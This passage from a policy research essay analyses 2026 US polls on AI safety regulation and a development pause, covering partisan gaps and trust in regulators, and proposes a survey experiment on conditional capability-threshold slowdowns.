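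The table also shows that the idea of a capability threshold was barely tested. Only the Sanders-Casar bill listed dangerous abilities, and its two progressive sponsors tied them to a ban. Sacks attacked a proposed compute threshold because of its cost. No Republican had to decide whether to honour a capability threshold they had already accepted.

The eight proposals differ in so many ways that even the pattern in the criticism could have other explanations. Only the proposals made after the Hugging Face break-in could cite it as an example. The election gave both parties a reason to take positions they might not hold in an ordinary year. The best-known call for a slowdown came from Amodei, whose company was already in a dispute with the administration, so some of the hostility to the plan may have been left over from that dispute.

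### Support for rules and support for a pause

Polls in 2026 showed broad support for AI safety rules, but much less agreement on stopping AI development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, and 91 percent thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. The question didn't mention any downsides or define "guardrails", so someone who wanted only age limits on chatbots could agree.

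In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Given four options for the pace of AI, 47 percent chose to slow down and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Together, 77 percent favored some kind of slowdown. In the same poll, 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal points out that it is unclear how people would rank that against safety. Opponents of a pause would ask the public to make that choice.

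A yes-or-no question can make a pause look much more popular. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar plan shortly after its announcement, and Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported it. The question covered both the pause and the ban, so some respondents may have liked one part more than the other. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had earlier found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove safety, and nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development. More than a third must have supported both, although the two policies can't be fully carried out at the same time.

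Support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safeguards, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. Support for banning a local data centre was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38 percent when the alternative had mandatory safeguards. If the same is true of frontier models, some people who tell pollsters they want a pause would settle for a safeguard trigger that lets development continue.

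### Where the parties differ

Several surveys give separate results for Democrats and Republicans. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on September 15 and 16. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* gives the party figures from the AI Policy Institute's June survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 people in February and March. The AP-NORC survey that Labow describes covered 2,140 adults in late September.

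| View | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI industry needs guardrails | AI Policy Institute | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Support the Sanders-Casar pause and ban | Data for Progress | 72% | 63% | 9 |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 77% | 53% | 24 |

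Republicans and Democrats differ little on what the government should do, but much more on whether things are going badly now. One likely reason is that a Republican president was in office and had made AI central to his economic plans, so answering the last two questions partly meant judging his record. Different firms asked these questions at different times, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, voters of both parties could support a conditional rule fairly easily, but would find it harder to agree that the condition had been met, because that requires judging the present, where they differ most.

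Which party governs also seems to affect whom people trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that polls Americans daily, recorded higher support for AI development among Republicans than Democrats from December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. The project suggests that people may favour a powerful technology more when their own party governs. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar split over AI companies, which Republicans and Democrats had viewed about equally in 2024. These findings don't prove that the change of government caused the change in opinion, but voters' trust in a regulator may depend on who is president.

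Some Republicans may not have settled views yet. In *Trump and AI*, 42 percent of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy, although 77 percent approved of his overall performance. AI also wasn't a priority for most voters before the autumn, even though many wanted the government to act. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported in May that 77 percent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, summarises a poll of 3,008 registered voters that began within days of that report. Only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues, although 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. A politician could therefore disagree with most voters on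 AI with little political risk, at least until the incidents and warnings that followed.

### An experiment that would test the claim

No published experiment seems to have varied both the condition for a slowdown and the party sponsoring it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked people to choose between pairs of proposals that randomly varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, relied on governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. None had a capability threshold or a named sponsor. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) varied which party's candidates it described as using AI deceptively and measured support for an AI moratorium, but it did not vary which party backed the moratorium.

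Two studies of political messages address trust more directly. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested quotations from well-known people but removed their names, so it can compare the messages but not the speakers. The research firm Engagious (2026) first cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to persuade people to worry about catastrophic risks, which worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. In the next round, it replaced the three names with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, and this account had a sizable persuasive effect.

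That result is encouraging for thresholds, which are also supposed to make people respond to an observed event instead of a speaker. But Engagious removed the names and added the incident at the same time, while the full details of the break-in were still emerging. People who are persuaded of a danger also may not accept a halt.

An experiment could directly test whether a capability threshold makes a slowdown seem less partisan. Everyone would read about the same slowdown, with two details varied at random. Half the participants would read that it starts immediately, and half that it starts only if independent evaluators find that a model has reached a stated ability. Within each half, some would read that the sponsor is a senator from their own party, and the rest that the senator is from the other party. If the threshold makes the slowdown seem less partisan, the sponsor's party should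 matter less in the conditional version.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the sponsor's party changes support by 10 points for an immediate pause but only 5 points for a conditional one. With support near 50 percent, the experiment would need about 7.84 × (4 × 0.25) / 0.05², or 3,136 people in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 5-point difference between those effects. That is more than 12,500 people in total, about ten times as many as Quinnipiac interviewed.

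Researchers should then return to the same participants a few weeks later and tell them, as part of the scenario, that evaluators have found a model above the threshold. They could vary which party holds the White House and ask whether the halt should go ahead. Some people probably support a conditional pause because they expect the condition never to be met, and only the second interview would show how many of them would still support the pause once it was.
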